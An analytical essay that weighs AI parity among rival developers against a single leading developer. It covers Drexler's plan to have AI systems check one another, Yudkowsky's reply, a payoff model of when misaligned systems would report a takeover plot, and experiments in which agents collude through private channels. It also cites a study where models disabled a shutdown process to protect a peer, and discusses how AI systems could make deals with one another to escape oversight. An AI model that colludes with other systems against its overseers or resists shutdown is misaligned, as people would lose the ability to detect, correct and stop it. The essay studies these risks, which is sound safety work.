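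*Collusion* here means that AI systems which are supposed to check one another instead cooperate against the people who rely on them. Drexler argued in 2019 that people can prevent collusion, and can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints that argument and extends it to carrying out plans. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to find problems with them, so a deceptive plan would succeed only if none of the critics reported the deception. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would each carry out a small part of it, and other systems would monitor the results.

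Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies his list to the systems of rival developers.

| Condition | Easier to collude | Harder to collude | Rival developers' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Few leading developers |
| If one refuses | The others can carry on | The plan fails | Depends on whether people believe a warning |
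| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Similar methods, competing owners |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Many agents can use the internet |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Agents do increasingly long tasks |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Each knows only its own task | Most learn from broad public text |

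Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to create the conditions that hinder collusion. For example, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks gives more stable results. This is plausible for one organisation designing a system for its own use. But several equally strong companies selling general-purpose agents don't create these conditions just by competing, and most rows of the table look unfavourable or mixed in that case.

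#### Yudkowsky's reply

When Drexler made this case in an online discussion, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine 20 systems, all much smarter than people, that could all do better by cooperating. He thought it hubris to expect people to make the systems betray one another instead. Each system might predict how the others think and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such an arrangement, because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could predict that well, they might as well make a deal with a single system.

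Drexler responded that anyone who dismisses a promising approach needs something like a proof, and that general remarks about smart entities don't provide one. He also objected to treating every highly capable system as a mind with its own goals, because a system can be superhuman at one task without being an agent.

Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked how people could use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and building strong defences before anyone had the stronger ones. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether those defences could be ready in time.

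Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the plan to a city of feuding sociopaths governed by children. The children offer treasure to anyone who reports a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths can take the treasure themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a monitor has to be smart enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not so smart that it becomes a threat itself. They expect the misaligned systems to be most tempted to collude just before people build an aligned superintelligence, because that would be the systems' last chance.

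#### When would a misaligned system report a plot?

Suppose *N* misaligned systems could take over with probability *s* and would split the world equally. Each expects a share of *s*/*N*. If people promise a share *r* to any system that exposes the plot, and can keep that promise with probability *k*, reporting pays when

*kr* > *s*/*N*.

If the plot has an 80% chance of success, each of two systems expects 40% of everything, while each of ten expects only 8%. So when more systems are involved, a smaller reward can persuade one to defect, as Drexler's argument suggests. But once the systems can take whatever they want, people can no longer keep their promise of a reward, so *k* drops to zero and no reward is large enough. The calculation also assumes that a system values half the world half as much as all of it. A system that cared mainly about a small, secure share would be easier to persuade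 to defect.

AI systems may also make deals more easily than people do. They could agree on terms in seconds, exchange ideas in a richer form than words, and perhaps inspect each other's code. Ideally for them, they would adopt a compromise goal that gave each as much as it could have won by fighting. European powers often fought each other but still agreed on how to divide up much of Africa.

Such deals face obstacles. A system may have no explicit goal to write into an agreement, and it can't easily verify that the code it has seen is the code its partner is running. Partners that want incompatible things also remain a threat to each other after they win. A system growing more slowly than its partners has a reason to betray them early, while it still has influence. These obstacles make a lasting alliance less likely, but a brief one might be enough to harm people.

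#### What models do in experiments

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from four companies play games in which each player gains by taking advantage of the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried the models in every combination. Then they added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the table, 0% is the score when everyone defects and 100% is the score when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after the mix of models has shifted towards those that scored well.

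| Arrangement | Initial result | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with a record of their past behaviour | 23% or 32%, depending on the record | Not calculated |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments for particular actions | 80% | 100% |

These results are encouraging for a coalition that needs its members' AI systems to work together. But misaligned systems could use the same kinds of agreement to collude, which is a concern for people who rely on the systems distrusting each other. In the experiment, the rules of the game enforced the contracts, so people could make collusion harder by denying AI systems any private way to make binding agreements. However, repeated interaction alone also produced considerable cooperation.

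*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies in 3,950 games about a shared risk. Each of six players starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk and paying could only cost them money.

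The models seemed to cooperate largely out of habit. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own payoff mattered, most paid less in the games without risk. In groups that mixed two companies' models, one player that stopped paying in the last round often ruined the result for everyone. Six players who each pay 2 a round reach exactly the 120 they need, so one missed payment leaves them at 118. Groups that had paid more than necessary could absorb the loss. A coalition only just strong enough to match the leader would be similarly fragile.

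Neither experiment gives models a chance to conspire against people. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It put AI agents into teams with jobs such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients, and gave two agents in each team a private channel. Nobody told the pair to seek an advantage over the rest of the team, but with 11 of 19 models they gained one, compared with teams that had no private channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, because about half the models would show some gain by chance even if the channel had no effect.

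When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Some agents planned to collude but didn't. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion, which supports Drexler's view that the design of a system matters. But most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show how rivals' systems would behave.

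METR's August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face is also evidence about copies from one developer, not rivals. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models from several developers misbehaved to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process.

Current models can evidently cooperate with models from other companies when the rules reward it, and most will favour a partner with little encouragement. Few experiments have tested whether they would do so against people's interests. The experiments also can't settle Yudkowsky's argument, because it concerns systems far more capable than these.

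### Is equal strength enough if attacking is easier?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between the first powerful AI system and the second. The first tries to disable the second before it can protect itself. If the attack takes *A* days to prepare, the defence takes *D* days and the second system arrives *L* days after the first, the second survives only if

*A* > *L* + *D*.

If the second system lags the first by 15 days and its defence takes another 3, it is ready on day 18 and survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack comes before the second system exists. At today's typical lags of four to eight months, the second system would survive only if an attack took even longer to prepare.

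With no lag, the condition becomes *A* > *D*, so equal strength is enough only if defenders can prepare faster than attackers. If attackers are faster, a system loses to an equally capable rival that attacks first.

The model assumes that the defender can't start until its own powerful system is ready. Drexler wants defenders to start earlier, with weaker systems. Starting 60 days before the first powerful system appears can outweigh a moderate lag. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the attacker uses hacking, engineered diseases or economic competition.

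#### Hacking

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attackers may benefit at first and the defenders later. To see why, suppose a program has 100 security flaws, both sides search for them independently, and an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender has missed. If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attack succeeds 63% of the time. If each finds half, it is almost certain to succeed. The chance falls back to 63% when each finds 99%, and to about 10% when each finds 99.9%.

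Equal strength therefore protects defenders only once they can find nearly every flaw. A coalition could reach that point sooner by sharing what its members find. Three followers that each find 90% of the flaws would together miss only 0.1%, and an attacker that also finds 90% would then succeed about 9% of the time. A follower working alone would almost certainly lose to the same attacker. But sharing helps this much only if the followers miss different flaws, and models that make similar mistakes on tests may also overlook the same bugs.

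Some evidence favours defenders and some favours attackers. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. Three months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. AISI's 2026 tests can't show which side would win because they included no active defenders.

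Finding a flaw also doesn't fix every computer that has it. Microsoft released a patch for the main flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed it. A developer can give defenders a head start by letting trusted organisations use a new model before attackers can get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works better when the developer is ahead of potential attackers than when everyone has similarly capable AI.

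#### Engineered diseases

Equal strength helps much less against an engineered pathogen. An attacker has to release it only once, and it then spreads on its own. Defenders have to detect it and protect billions of people. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slows it.

AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick in 2020. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January, but needed until December to test it, manufacture the first doses and get American authorisation. Several equally capable AI systems could help with testing and manufacturing, but factories would still take time to build.

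Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people without expertise make biological weapons. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that such people could succeed. An attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work, which gives others a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, and governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation before they know which disease is coming.

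These defences depend on preparation more than on matching the attacker's AI. Threatening to retaliate might deter a government, whose own people could catch the disease, but not an AI that didn't need people. Spreading capable models widely would increase the number of possible attackers. If 1,000 groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be 63%.

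#### Economic competition

In ordinary competition, a leader can't destroy its rivals overnight. Customers can switch to another company, so a follower with a similar product can stay in business and catch up later. The short leads on Epoch's index and the growing variety of developers on OpenRouter suggest that followers have managed this so far. In Sytsma's model, they could stop catching up if better technology and wider use kept reinforcing each other. Even then, they would probably have years to respond, which they wouldn't have in a successful cyberattack.

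Competition between equally capable AI systems can still leave people worse off. If AI systems can do nearly all work, ten rival companies may replace workers just as fast as one would. Competition would keep prices down and stop one owner from taking everything, but people would still need property, redistributive taxes or political power to get a share.

### What do parity and a single lead each cost?

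A leading developer can test a new model for as long as its closest rival needs to catch up, without falling behind. A developer that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it waits, unless they wait too. Coordinating this gets harder as the number of evenly matched developers grows, because they all have to agree to wait and each has to believe that the others are doing so.

This is a good reason to expect racing to reduce safety margins, but we can't tell from it by how much. To find out, researchers could compare how long the same developer tests its models when it is well ahead and when it is level with its rivals. A leader may also waste its extra time, especially if it wrongly believes a secret rival is close behind.

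Several powerful AI systems could also go to war with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that such a war could kill or injure human civilians even if many of the systems were aligned. They still think several systems are safer on balance than one, but they accept that frequent, lasting conflict would reverse that judgement.

A single leader avoids these problems by concentrating power. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* warns that people could also turn an effort to build one dominant, aligned AI to other ends. An AI that obeys its owner does little to protect everyone else if the owner wants to rule them. Forethought expects rivals to scrutinise one another's models, but a single leader would have no rivals to do this. Employees who object would have no comparable place to work, and the government might have to rely on the project's own account of what its AI can do.

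To compare these risks with invented numbers, suppose a single leader with time for testing has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and racing raises that to 15% for each of three equal developers. Suppose also that any developer, alone or not, has a 10% chance of trying to seize power. If these two dangers are independent, the leader has a 19% chance of at least one of them, and each racing developer has a 23.5% chance.

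| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A single leader | 19% |
| Three equals that fail independently, where any two can contain the third | 14% |
| Three equals that all fail or all succeed together | 23.5% |
| Three equals that fail independently, where one failure is enough for disaster | 55% |

If two developers can contain the third, parity is safer than a single leader until racing doubles each developer's chance of losing control, from 10% to 20%. If they can't, each additional developer increases the overall risk. The example assumes that a single leader always succeeds at seizing power, which is too pessimistic if governments can still stop it. It also ignores the possibility that rivals would deter one another from trying.

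Supporters of parity would have to show that developers' AI systems fail in different ways, and that the remaining systems would report a dangerous one even when they could gain by joining it. They would also have to show that defenders could act in time, which looks more realistic for hacking and economic competition than for engineered diseases. For diseases, they would have to explain how parity could exist without giving many more people dangerous capabilities.

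Supporters of a single leading developer would have to show that it would use its lead to make its AI safer, and that people could still remove its owners or stop its AI if trusting either turned out to be a mistake. They also need a reason to expect a careful developer to take the lead. Showing that racing is dangerous isn't enough, because racing might add less danger than giving one group power that nobody else can check.

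Developers could test some of this now by having two companies' AI systems defend a realistic network against a third company's, then repeating the exercise with a hidden flaw that all three systems share.
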